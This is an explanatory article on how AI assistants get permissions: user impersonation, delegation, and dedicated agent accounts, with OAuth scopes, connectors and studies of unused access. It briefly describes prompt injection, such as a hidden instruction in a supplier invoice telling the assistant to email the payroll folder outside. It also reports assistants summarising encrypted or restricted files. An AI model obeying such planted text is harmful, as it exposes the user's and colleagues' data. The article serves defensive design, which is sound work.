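# Least-privilege access for AI assistants: using the user's permissions or a separate agent account

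## Whose permissions an AI assistant uses, and whose name is recorded

The AI assistants discussed here, which most of the technical literature calls "agents", are programs built around a language model. They can open files, search a mailbox, send messages and change records in a company's systems. The people who wrote the access rules for those systems had employees and ordinary software in mind. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways to give an assistant permission to act. The user can delegate authority to the assistant, which then acts on the user's behalf, or an organisation can issue authority to an identity that belongs to the assistant alone.

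Suppose Dana, an accounts clerk, asks an AI assistant to summarise one supplier's unpaid invoices. Her login gives her access to all the company's invoices and an old payroll folder, and it lets her approve payments. The assistant only needs to read that supplier's invoices. Decisions that Dana probably never sees determine what the assistant can access and whose name appears in the invoice system's log.

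### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model only produces output, so other software has to carry out any action it requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process for the company's Claude models. A developer first gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. Given Dana's request, the model outputs a structured request containing the name of a tool, such as one that searches invoices, and arguments such as the supplier's name. The developer's application runs the search with those arguments and sends the result back to the model. The model may then output another request, perhaps because the search returned invoice numbers without amounts, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the code instead.

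The invoice system receives requests from the software around the model, never from the model itself, and accepts or refuses each one based on the credential attached. What the assistant is allowed to do therefore depends largely on which credentials that software holds.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that four parties may all be distinct when an AI agent makes a request: the actor that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. A conventional application separates these roles less, because it ties permission to a signed-in user or to a particular object or transaction.

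The list of tools also doesn't settle what the assistant may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between the available tools, which show what an agent can invoke, and authorization, which governs what it may do. Dana's assistant might have a payment-approval tool that fails every time because the payment system rejects its credential. More worryingly, it might have no such tool but hold a credential that the payment system would accept, and be able to send the request through a general-purpose tool such as a command line.

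### Identities, tokens and scopes

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting access to certain information. Its glossary defines a permission as one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it. Identity is an even weaker guide to permission when the requester is an agent. Surapani and colleagues observe that knowing a request came from a particular agent does not establish that the agent may perform the requested action for a given person.

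OAuth, a widely used framework for granting applications access to online services, exists largely so that Dana doesn't have to give the assistant her password, which would be the crudest way to grant it access. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a revision still in draft in October 2026, describes how an application can obtain limited access either on behalf of the person who controls the resource, after that person approves, or on its own behalf. The application gets an access token instead of a password. In an older working copy of the draft, the IETF, which publishes internet standards, defines the token as a credential that represents specific access attributes, such as scope and lifetime.

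A token's scope is a named limit, such as "read invoices", and its lifetime is how long it works. Many tokens are "bearer" tokens, which a program can use without further proof that it is entitled to them, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. Scopes can also be coarse. If the invoices and the old payroll folder are in the same file store, a token for Dana's account with the scope "read files" covers both.

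Software that runs unattended also needs an identity, and service accounts provided one long before AI agents existed. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, applications or computing workloads typically use these accounts, rather than people. The accounts have no passwords, and nobody can sign in to them through a browser. An application that authenticates as a service account can access everything the account has permission to access.

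Google also offers domain-wide delegation, which lets an application authenticate as one of the organisation's users instead. Both ways of giving software access are therefore older than AI assistants.

Dedicated agent accounts grew out of service accounts. Microsoft, which issues agent accounts through its identity service Entra, says it made them a separate type partly because ordinary application identities are expected to last a long time and have a known owner. An agent might exist for only a few minutes, and an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Microsoft also wants organisations to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's, and to keep agents away from the most critical administrative roles.

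### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard way to limit what any of these identities can do is to apply the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder set it down as a design rule that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires.

Whether a permission is excessive depends on the job it is used for. Dana's job as a clerk includes approving payments, so she should have that permission. The assistant doesn't need it, because she has only asked for a summary. (Neither of them needs the payroll folder.) An assistant with all of Dana's legitimate permissions can therefore break the least-privilege rule even where Dana complies with it. Parkinson and colleagues explain why this is hard to fix by careful setup alone. A general-purpose agent takes on very different tasks and may discover new subgoals halfway through one,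 so any single set of permissions wide enough for all its tasks will often exceed what a given task needs.

Excess permission is risky partly because a program may use it for a purpose its owner didn't intend. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file in that directory, so it gave the compiler permission to write there. The directory also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing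 records.

It is hard to say who made the mistake. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and Hardy argues that it became wrong only when the company added the licence. The obvious patches don't work well. Refusing to write to any file in the system directory would block someone with a legitimate reason to send output there, and refusing only the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed.

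Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence, and could not mark which one it was using for each file. This makes it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that someone without those permissions can direct.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file, but applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorize its use. Under that design, a user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability that would let the compiler write to it.

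An assistant with its own account is in much the same position as the compiler, because it serves Dana but also holds permissions that did not come from her. An assistant that uses only Dana's access can still become someone else's deputy, because strangers write some of what it reads. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the assistant reads, and the assistant follows it as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a hidden instruction to open the payroll folder and email the contents to an outside address.

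David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a model processes both instructions and data as a sequence of tokens (fragments of text, not access tokens), with no built-in boundary between them. He thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix, though researchers are still working on defences. He wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and permissions are the most obvious of these. This advice does not depend on his forecast being exactly right.

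### Two questions that sound like one

People often describe an assistant as "acting as the user". This could mean that the assistant can access whatever the user can, or that the receiving system records only the user's name, and either can be true without the other.

The confusion between permissions and accountability goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder, who define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". Under that definition, the principal whose permissions are used is also the one whose name is recorded. When an assistant uses the invoice system for Dana, these can be different principals, so someone has to decide both whose permissions limit the assistant and whose name the invoice system records.

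| Arrangement | Whose permissions set the limit | Whose name the receiving system records |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The user's | The user's only |
| Delegation | The user's, or the user's and the agent's together | Both |
| Dedicated agent account | The agent's | The agent's |
| Dedicated account that looks like a user | The agent's | The agent's, as a user account |

The terms impersonation and delegation come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one token for another. Under the standard's definition of impersonation, the agent has all the user's rights within a defined context and is "indistinguishable from" the user there. If Dana's assistant opens invoices this way, the invoice log records that Dana opened them.

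An assistant that impersonates Dana can't necessarily do everything she can. Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation limited in scope or time, or to a single use. For example, a token might let the assistant impersonate Dana for ten minutes, only to read invoices. Its access would be narrow, but the log still wouldn't show that an agent was involved. What an assistant can access and whose name is recorded are therefore separate properties, though "acts as the user" can refer to either.

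Delegation keeps the two identities separate. The agent acts as Dana's representative, and the token names both of them. In Microsoft's version, the access rights are the user's, and the user controls which of them pass to the agent. An organisation can also require that the agent's own permissions allow the action, a rule known as permission intersection. A token can name both identities without this rule being in force, so the table gives delegation two possible limits. Inherited access means that the assistant can reach whatever Dana can reach. It describes only the limits on access, so it can be combined with either impersonation or delegation.

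Jones and colleagues note that some situations fit neither term, such as a principal acting directly on its own behalf. A dedicated agent account works this way. Microsoft recommends one for scheduled tasks, monitoring and other work that needs no user context. The assistant's access then doesn't depend on Dana's permissions. If the account can read only invoices, the assistant can't open the payroll folder, even though Dana can. The log records the agent's name, and Dana's is absent unless some other record links the job to her.

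Many services were built for people, and some accept requests only from user identities. Some organisations also want an agent to have a mailbox and a place in the team chat. For these cases, covered by the last row of the table, Microsoft offers what it calls the agent's user account. Each agent identity can have at most one. The account has no password or passkey, cannot hold privileged administrator roles, and authenticates only with a token issued to its agent identity. However, its tokens identify it as a user to the receiving service.

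Microsoft's documentation says that the agent identity can "impersonate" this account, which is confusing because no human employee is involved. The agent is acting as its own second account, and Dana's name appears nowhere. The account also has its own permissions, but it can join groups and inherit their permissions. For example, if an administrator adds it to the accounts department's group so that it can read invoices, the agent can also approve payments if the group is allowed to.

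## How an assistant works with the user's existing access

Dana's assistant can use the access she already has, so her company doesn't have to create an account for it. The assistant can get that access through a browser or program where she is already signed in, a personal token that she creates and hands over, or a sign-in that issues the assistant its own token for her data. In every case, the assistant can do no more than her permissions allow. The methods differ in how much of her access the assistant gets and how much information the invoice system has about who is making a request.

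### A browser session or credentials on the user's machine

When Dana signs in to the invoice system in a browser, the system sends back a session cookie, a short string that the browser attaches to later requests so that she doesn't have to keep typing her password. When an assistant controls her browser, clicking and typing in her open pages, the browser attaches the same cookie. The invoice system checks that the session is still valid and that Dana is allowed to take the requested action. It checked her password and any second factor when she signed in, and it normally won't repeat those checks when an assistant takes over the browser. Its log attributes the assistant's actions to Dana. Unusually fast clicking might suggest that an assistant is involved, but the system can't verify it. This is impersonation as defined above, although nobody issued a token for it.

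Assistants that run on the user's computer work in a similar way. A coding assistant can run commands, and command-line programs often keep their credentials in files that any program running under the user's account can read. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, discusses coding assistants such as Kiro and Claude Code and tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its credentials allow. That access could come from OAuth scopes, AWS permissions or API keys, which are fixed strings that identify a program or its owner to a service. The advice is especially important here because nobody has narrowed the credentials to suit the assistant. Dana's session lets her approve payments, so an assistant using that session can approve them too.

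An assistant that reads from an open window can also bypass a restriction that applies elsewhere. Microsoft 365 can encrypt a document so that a user has the right to view it (VIEW) but not to copy text from it (EXTRACT). Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, normally won't summarise such a document. However, Microsoft says that Copilot in the Edge browser can refer to encrypted content already open in the active tab, even when the user lacks EXTRACT, unless the organisation uses data loss prevention in Edge.

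### A personal token

Many services let users create a long-lived token in their account settings, mainly for use in scripts. Dana could create one for the invoice system, name it "assistant" and paste it into the assistant's configuration. When the assistant uses the token, the service looks up Dana's account and checks that the token is still valid and that her account has permission for the action. If the service supports token scopes, it checks those too. Dana could then limit the token to reading invoices, though some users might select every scope to avoid errors later.

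The service can usually tell that a request came with a token and not from a browser session. It may also log which token was used, so naming the token "assistant" helps anyone reading the log. But the service can't confirm that the assistant sent the request. Dana might paste the same token into a reporting script, or a thief might use it until it expires, which could take a year.

If the token is stored in a configuration file that the assistant can open, the model can read the token, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model repeat it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes the safer design, in which the surrounding software attaches credentials to requests and never puts them in the model's input. A token that a user pastes into a chat doesn't have this protection.

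### Signing in to connect the assistant

OAuth replaces the pasted token with a sign-in page. ChatGPT's connection to SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing an organisation's files, works this way. An administrator first makes the SharePoint app available in the company's ChatGPT workspace. Dana then connects it, signs in with her Microsoft work account and sees the permissions ChatGPT is requesting. Some companies require an administrator to approve the permissions first. After approval, ChatGPT stores a refresh token, which it can exchange for short-lived access tokens when Dana asks about a file.

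OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists the two scopes that live search needs, Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All. Both are delegated permissions, so despite the "All" in their names, they cover only the files and sites that the signed-in user can access. With these scopes alone, ChatGPT can read the files that Dana can read, but it can't change any of them, even those that Dana can edit. Changing a file requires a further scope, and an administrator must also enable the corresponding action in ChatGPT.

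SharePoint gets more information from these requests than from clicks in Dana's browser. Microsoft describes the access token as representing both the signed-in user and the app, so SharePoint can check her permissions and also identify that the request came through ChatGPT. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Stop Microsoft 365 Users Uploading SharePoint Online and OneDrive* (2025), if a company lets users approve apps, the first one who tries to connect a work OneDrive account to ChatGPT creates an entry for ChatGPT in the company's Entra directory. Administrators can see this entry and the permissions ChatGPT holds, whereas an assistant that borrows a browser session creates no entry. Administrators can prevent users from connecting ChatGPT this way by not letting them approve apps.

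SharePoint checks whether the user, app and scope are permitted, but not whether a request matches what the user asked for. If a user with payroll access asks about one supplier's invoices and ChatGPT requests the payroll folder, SharePoint returns it. Microsoft's narrower Sites.Selected permission limits an app to chosen sites, but OpenAI doesn't support it for live search. A company that wants to keep ChatGPT out of the payroll site has to use an allowlist in ChatGPT's own settings, enforced by OpenAI rather than Microsoft.

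### From question to answer in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Checking permissions is simple when a user requests one named file. But Dana is more likely to ask "What do we still owe Harlow Supplies?", and the assistant then has to find the relevant files among everything the company has stored. A fast search needs an index prepared in advance. That index includes files Dana can't open, so the search has to check Dana's permissions.

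Microsoft builds such an index for Copilot from the text-based files in an organisation's SharePoint sites. It converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. A search for "owe" can then find an invoice marked "outstanding". Dana's question goes through these steps:

1. Dana types her question, and the office program sends it to Copilot.
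2. Copilot searches the index and Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reads a company's Microsoft 365 data.
3. The search returns only material that Dana already has permission to see. Payroll files might match her words well, but if she can't open them, the search leaves them out.
4. Copilot adds the text it found to her question and sends both to the language model.
5. The model produces a response. Copilot consults Graph and the index again for post-processing, then shows Dana the answer.

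This is secure because files are filtered before the model reads them. The model can't reveal the text of a file it never received, however the user words the question. An assistant that reads every file and is told not to reveal payroll data doesn't offer that assurance. Microsoft says that running inside its service doesn't give Copilot access to all of the organisation's data, and that Copilot also follows the organisation's rules on multifactor authentication and which devices may connect.

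Copilot sometimes can't use a file that Dana can open. If she has the VIEW right to an encrypted file but not EXTRACT, Copilot gives her a link instead of a summary, and she can open the file herself. Microsoft lists exceptions besides the one for Edge. Organisations can attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to files, and a label can also encrypt the file. If someone has encrypted a file separately from its label, Copilot's chat may return the content even if Dana lacks EXTRACT.

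The index can lag behind the files. It adds new documents from shared SharePoint sites daily, so Copilot may miss an invoice that arrived this morning. The delay is inconvenient for Dana but doesn't expose anything.

### Live queries and copied files

Microsoft owns both Copilot and SharePoint, which makes it easier to keep search results consistent with permissions. A company that uses another firm's assistant, or wants Copilot to search another firm's storage, needs a connector between the assistant and the storage. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes two types for Copilot. Federated connectors use the user's sign-in to fetch data from the source when the user asks. Synced connectors copy content into an index beforehand, along with each item's access control list, which records who may open it. Copilot then uses the copied lists to filter its results.

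A live query reflects a withdrawn permission sooner than a synced index does. Suppose an administrator removes Dana's access to the payroll folder at 10:05. A live query on Dana's behalf at 10:06 fails. If the synced index last copied its permissions at 10:00, it still lists Dana as having access, and the assistant can quote from the folder until the next sync.

The delay in picking up permission changes depends on the product. In June 2026, OpenAI described hourly updates for its synced apps. According to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap entry *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365): Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), Microsoft's own synced connectors used to pick up permission changes only during a full crawl of the source, which ran once a day by default for most connectors. Microsoft has since added more frequent permission updates. *Copilot Connector Permissions*, the documentation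 for the document-management product Therefore, says that permission changes usually take three to six hours to reach Copilot's index, but that disabling a user in Therefore never affects the index. An administrator has to disable the user in Entra instead.

Synced connectors may not use the employee's access to collect the data either. OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT* describes a now-retired connector for Teams, Microsoft's chat service. An administrator chose what to sync and approved application permissions, which work without any user signing in. These permissions let the connector read all chat messages, all channel messages and the membership of every team. OpenAI then used the copied membership records to decide which messages ChatGPT could retrieve for each employee. To Dana this would look just like inherited access, but OpenAI, rather than Microsoft,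 had to apply Dana's limits.

Vendors have been moving towards live access. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* on 16 October 2026 that it had retired administrator-managed sync, and directed customers to its real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams. Microsoft made its federated connectors generally available from late April 2026, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft still offers synced connectors, which suit searches across a large body of documents. Live access also carries a risk, because the source still sends file contents to the assistant's vendor. Microsoft points out that the vendor can then store, summarise or redistribute them.

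### Microsoft's comparison of four assistants

Microsoft compared how its own Copilot and three rivals, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, handled SharePoint files, with results as of 18 May 2026. It gave each assistant the same prompt, "Summarize" followed by the file's name and a link, and varied the restrictions on the file. Some files contained sensitive information, such as card or identity numbers that Microsoft's software can recognise, some carried labels, and some fell under a data loss prevention policy, a rule that blocks certain uses of sensitive content.

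| State of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| User has access; no label or sensitive information | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Sensitive information and a label; policy blocks Copilot | Blocked | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Encrypted by its label; user has access | Reads it | Can't decrypt it | Can't decrypt it | Can't decrypt it |
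| Encrypted by its label; policy blocks Copilot | Blocked | Can't decrypt it | Can't decrypt it | Decrypts a preview |
| Encrypted without EXTRACT; open in Excel | Blocked | Summarises it | Not applicable | Summarises it |
| On a site restricted to groups that exclude the user | No access | No access | No access | Gives a summary from search metadata |

No assistant opened a file that the user couldn't access. But in the last row, Claude told a user outside the permitted groups that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. Microsoft adds that for ChatGPT and Gemini, any synced connector would reflect the permissions at the last sync.

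Labels and data-loss rules were much less reliable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude read a labelled file that Copilot refused to process, which isn't very surprising because the policy in the test was one that blocks Copilot. The result still matters to a company that believes it has closed a file to AI assistants in general. The Excel result is more serious, because the file's encryption itself withheld the right to extract text, yet the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised the file while the user had it open.

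Microsoft published these results in a document that also promotes Copilot, and it doesn't report how often it repeated each test. It also doesn't explain why Claude couldn't decrypt a labelled file in one condition, yet decrypted a preview when a blocking policy also applied. Copilot wasn't always stricter. Like the other three, it read a file containing sensitive information when nobody had labelled it. Microsoft is right to criticise rivals' synced connectors for stale permissions, but its own synced connectors copy permissions too.

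OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that administrators can now exclude SharePoint files with selected sensitivity labels, which could change ChatGPT's result for labelled files.

### Leaving enforcement to the services that hold the data

A company that builds its own agent has to decide which component will enforce each user's limits. For a user who may see only Finance records, it could give the agent a credential for the whole customer database and write code that restricts each query to those records. An attacker who manipulates the agent, or finds a bug in that code, could then reach the whole database.

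AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an alternative in which the agent should be "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". In its example, Sales and Finance employees use the same agent, but Sales should see contracts and Finance invoices. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* also describes this approach.

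If Dana used this agent, her sign-in would produce signed tokens stating that she works in Finance. AWS's software checks one of them before any of the agent's code runs. The agent exchanges another at AWS's credential service for temporary credentials that are tagged "Finance" and last 15 minutes. The database groups records by department, and an access policy allows these credentials to read only the Finance group. If a hidden instruction makes the agent request Sales contracts, AWS refuses. The agent can't change the tag, which comes from the signed token, and its own role has no direct access to the database.

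Salesforce, which holds other customer records in the example, doesn't use AWS's access policies, so AWS's software exchanges Dana's sign-in for a token that Salesforce recognises as hers. The agent can request the ten latest sales opportunities without a department filter, because Salesforce's own sharing rules determine which records it returns.

Document search is the weak point in AWS's example because the agent's code adds the department filter itself, and AWS's access policies can't check that filter. AWS acknowledges this and suggests a separate document collection for each department where a company needs stricter isolation. AWS's claim that no prompt manipulation can bypass the boundaries therefore fits the database and Salesforce, but not document search. The database limit is also only as precise as the tag. If Dana should see fewer invoices than her manager, the "Finance" tag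 won't distinguish them, and the company would need to tag roles or projects instead.

### When the benefits of inheritance hold

The case for inherited access is that Dana's company has already decided what she may read. An assistant that relies on those decisions should need no second permission system and should never show her more than she could open directly. Its access should also change as soon as she changes jobs. Whether each of these holds depends on how the company sets up the assistant.

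The company avoids a second permission system if the service holding the data checks the user's permissions on every request. ChatGPT's live SharePoint app does this, so nobody has to tell OpenAI which invoices Dana can open. Administrators still have to manage the provider's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's action settings, which OpenAI treats as separate checks, so changing one doesn't update the others. That is much less work than keeping a second list of which files each employee can open, but settings can still conflict. When OpenAI offered both live and synced Teams apps, a sensitivity-label filter on the synced app didn't apply to the live one, and ChatGPT could read from either. AWS's pattern needs more upkeep, including a correct department and a matching Salesforce identifier for every user.

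The assistant must check every item against the current permissions of everyone who will read the answer, so that Dana sees no more through it than she could directly. In a private chat, Dana is the only reader. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of the other members. Microsoft says the agent could therefore summarise files that some members can't open. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off.

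Shared connections cause a similar problem. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced recurring team tasks, in which the connected account determines what the task can access. If that account belongs to Dana's manager, the results could include material from files that Dana can't open. An administrator can also remove the permission check on a Microsoft synced connector by making its content "Visible to everyone" in the organisation. Even when the check works, Microsoft notes that Copilot can use broadly shared files that Dana doesn't know about.

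A job change alters the assistant's access immediately if someone updates the permissions at the source, the assistant queries that source live, and its credentials don't carry the old permissions. If Dana moves to Sales and nobody removes her from the accounts group, both she and the assistant can still read the invoices. In AWS's database example, access can lag even after someone updates her record. A token issued that morning still lists her under Finance until it expires, and credentials obtained just before then can last another 15 minutes. A personal token normally follows Dana's current permissions, so it would lose access to the invoices when she does, but it might also gain access to Sales files she never meant the assistant to read.

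Removing a permission also doesn't erase earlier answers. Copilot saves its conversations in the user's chat history, so a summary of the payroll folder could remain there after Dana loses access to the folder.

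## Permissions the user holds but does not need

Suppose that three years ago Dana covered for a colleague on leave, and an administrator added her for six weeks to a group that can read the payroll. The colleague came back, but nobody removed Dana from the group. If her assistant inherits her access, it gets the leftover payroll permission along with the ones she uses every day.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, describes the same pattern across large companies. They grant access to unblock a project, fix a problem or run a report, and never take it back. Incentives explain much of this, because removing a permission might stop someone from working and prompt a quick complaint to the administrator, while leaving it in place usually doesn't.

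Dana could also have gained access without anyone adding her to a group. Overshared files are open to more people than their owners intended. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) lists the usual causes in SharePoint. A site's privacy setting may admit the whole organisation, or its default sharing option may be "everyone". Someone may have shared a file with the built-in group "everyone except external users", which sounds restrictive but includes every employee. A folder's permissions can also stop matching those of its site. For example, an owner might limit a site to payroll staff without realising that one folder has kept older, looser settings. Minasyan, who works at Microsoft, attributes most internal oversharing to configuration rather than malice.

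Users of business applications also hold permissions they don't need. In Salesforce, a profile is a bundle of permissions that an administrator assigns to a user. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains that Salesforce recommends minimal profiles, with separate permission sets for particular duties, but that companies tend to put the extra permissions in the profile instead. When one salesperson needs to export a report, the easy fix is to add that permission to the profile, which lets everyone with the profile export reports. Most of the organisations in Cyera's analysis gave about 5% of users administrative access, but several gave it to nearly 30%. Two Salesforce permissions, View All Data and Modify All Data, override the rules on which records each person may see. If a user holds either one, those rules don't limit what an assistant using that user's permissions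 can see.

### What search changes

Before Dana's company adopts an assistant, the payroll folder has some informal protection because she has forgotten it exists. This protection is incomplete, since she could still remember the site and browse to it, or come across the folder in an ordinary search.

An assistant removes most of the remaining difficulty of finding a file, because whenever Dana asks a question, it can search by meaning across everything she can open. If she asks why staff costs rose in March, an old payroll spreadsheet may be an excellent match. Copilot's permission filter doesn't remove the spreadsheet, because Dana has permission to open it, so she could learn her colleagues' salaries without looking for them.

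Graham Neray, Oso's chief executive, argues in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that excess access used to be tolerable because employees used judgment and worked slowly. An employee who stumbles on the payroll might close the file for fear of losing her job, and she can only read so much in a day. An AI agent has no job to lose and can take hundreds of actions per second.

Neray is right about speed, but he also predicts that agents will use the access people never touch, and the study observed only workers. Over 90 days, those workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could access. Oso contrasts this with an agent that could open all of them in seconds, a figure it labels as illustrative. An assistant answering a question about invoices may need only a few passages, but the payroll folder is at risk because those passages can now come from any file Dana can open, including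 ones she has forgotten or never knew about.

### How much access goes unused

Oso and Cyera found that workers left about 96% of their permissions unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite two older figures to argue for changing how agents get permissions. Identities in one vendor's analysis of several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

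The source cited for the 1% figure is a Microsoft blog post (2023) that summarises the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022).

| Study | Who or what held the permissions | What it counted | Result | Who produced or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oso and Cyera | 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion application permissions | Permissions used over 90 days | 4% | Two companies that sell access controls and data security |
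| Microsoft | People and software using Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds | Granted permissions that the holders used | 1% | Microsoft, in a report promoting its permissions-management product |
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 447,238 GitHub workflows | Workflow files that left the default permissions in place | 99.8% | US research and defence agencies |

We can infer very little about Dana's payroll folder from the 96% figure because of how Oso defines usage. If Dana has permission to read documents and opens a single invoice, she has used 100% of that permission, however many other documents she could have opened. The 9% figure comes from Oso's separate measure of access to individual records, which is more relevant to an assistant that searches files. Oso also found that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data, which matters for assistants that can do more than read.

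Much of the unused access seems to belong to people who never open the application. According to Oso, in most applications only 4 in 100 workers take any action over 90 days, and those workers use 17% of the permissions available to them. Multiplying those two numbers gives less than 1%, which is lower than the overall figure of 4%, and Oso doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps the 4-in-100 figure describes a typical application, while the overall figure also includes a few that nearly everyone uses.

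Both companies have a commercial interest in a high number. Neray acknowledges this, and says he told his staff he would shave his head if companies turned out not to be grossly over-permissioned. The data come from companies that already pay for tools to manage access and data risk. In Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), the press release for the study, Neray says the gap at an average company is "almost certainly worse". That may be true, but the sample can't confirm it. Oso also believes that nobody had measured the use of permissions in production before, but Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) had already found that, at over 150 organisations, more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's report covered cloud infrastructure, not workplace applications.

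Microsoft's 1% figure is so low partly because it mostly covers software identities and includes many accounts with very broad access. In the 2023 report, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments, software identities outnumbered people ten to one, and over 60% of all identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. More than half were what Microsoft calls super admins, which have access to every permission and every resource. The main cloud platforms offer over 40,000 permissions between them, so an identity that held them all would have to use more than 400 to reach 1%. Even a busy administrator could look almost idle on this measure. The unused permissions are still dangerous, since anyone who steals a super admin account gets access to everything, but a company can learn little from the figure about which files its accounts clerks can open.

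The following year, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the figure at 2%. That isn't good evidence of improvement, because the two reports describe their data differently. The newer one counted 209 million identities across customers of Microsoft's permissions product, while the older one describes its data as risk assessments.

The GitHub study's 99.8% figure, by contrast, is the share of workflow files that didn't set their own permissions. A workflow is a set of automated steps, such as running tests whenever a programmer changes a project's code. At the time of the study, GitHub let each workflow change that code unless its file said otherwise. Koishybayev and colleagues found that only about 900 of the 447,238 files set their own permissions. They didn't check whether each workflow used its write access.

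Some of those workflows probably needed write access. The researchers sampled projects in which GitHub's automation account had been active, and they acknowledge that this favours workflows that change the project or interact with GitHub's systems. They argue that write access by default breaks the least-privilege rule because such automation should mostly need to read code and publish the finished software. That's a reasonable view of the default, but it doesn't show that 99.8% of individual workflows had more access than they needed. The study is much better evidence that people rarely change a default, which is also a warning about a file store that shares with everyone by default.

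These percentages measure different things, so it would be a mistake to rank them or treat them as estimates of one quantity. One covers what employees do in business applications, another mostly covers software in cloud infrastructure, and the GitHub figure counts a setting. Even vendors studying similar systems get very different numbers when they use different definitions. Veza, an identity-security company, reports that 16.5% of permissions belong to inactive users. That is far lower than 96%, but it excludes the permissions that active users hold and don't use.

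The studies support the claim that people and programs often hold far more access than they use, and that few organisations later remove the excess. None of the studies measured AI assistants, or how often employees can open a folder like Dana's.

### What each remedy leaves in place

Someone who knows the job has to decide which unused permissions to remove, because 90 days is a short window for work that follows the calendar. Dana might prepare the year-end accounts every January and approve payments only when her manager is on holiday. A usage log from the spring would show both permissions as dormant, and removing them would cause trouble months later. Cyera says companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing", and that is probably right most of the time for an account that someone has never opened.

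Access reviews try to involve the site's owner. In SharePoint, an administrator can run a report that shows how many people can open each site, taking overlapping groups into account, and then ask the owner to review the list. A careful owner would remove Dana's access to the payroll folder. Of the remedies discussed here, only this one corrects the permission itself, but it requires an owner who responds and knows who needs access to what. It also leaves in place the default that caused the oversharing, so new files can be overshared too.

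Old material is easy to miss. Microsoft's default risk assessment runs weekly on an organisation's 100 most active sites, according to Minasyan, and a forgotten payroll folder is unlikely to be on one of them. Administrators can run custom assessments on other sites, but they have to know which to choose. Another Microsoft tool looks for stale and ownerless content. Ke and Minasyan (2026), in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, explain that if the owners don't respond, it can archive the content or make it read-only. Making the payroll read-only would stop Dana from editing it, but her assistant could still read it.

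Restricted Access Control works faster. An administrator names a group, and only its members can open the site, even if someone has overshared individual files inside it. Ke and Minasyan say that Copilot respects this limit. It suits a site that holds only payroll. But if the payroll folder is on the accounts department's main site, the permitted group has to include Dana, and the restriction won't keep her out of that folder. The loose permissions also remain in place and could take effect again if an administrator lifts the restriction. In Microsoft's comparison, Claude produced a summary from search metadata, so the restriction may not hide everything from other vendors' assistants.

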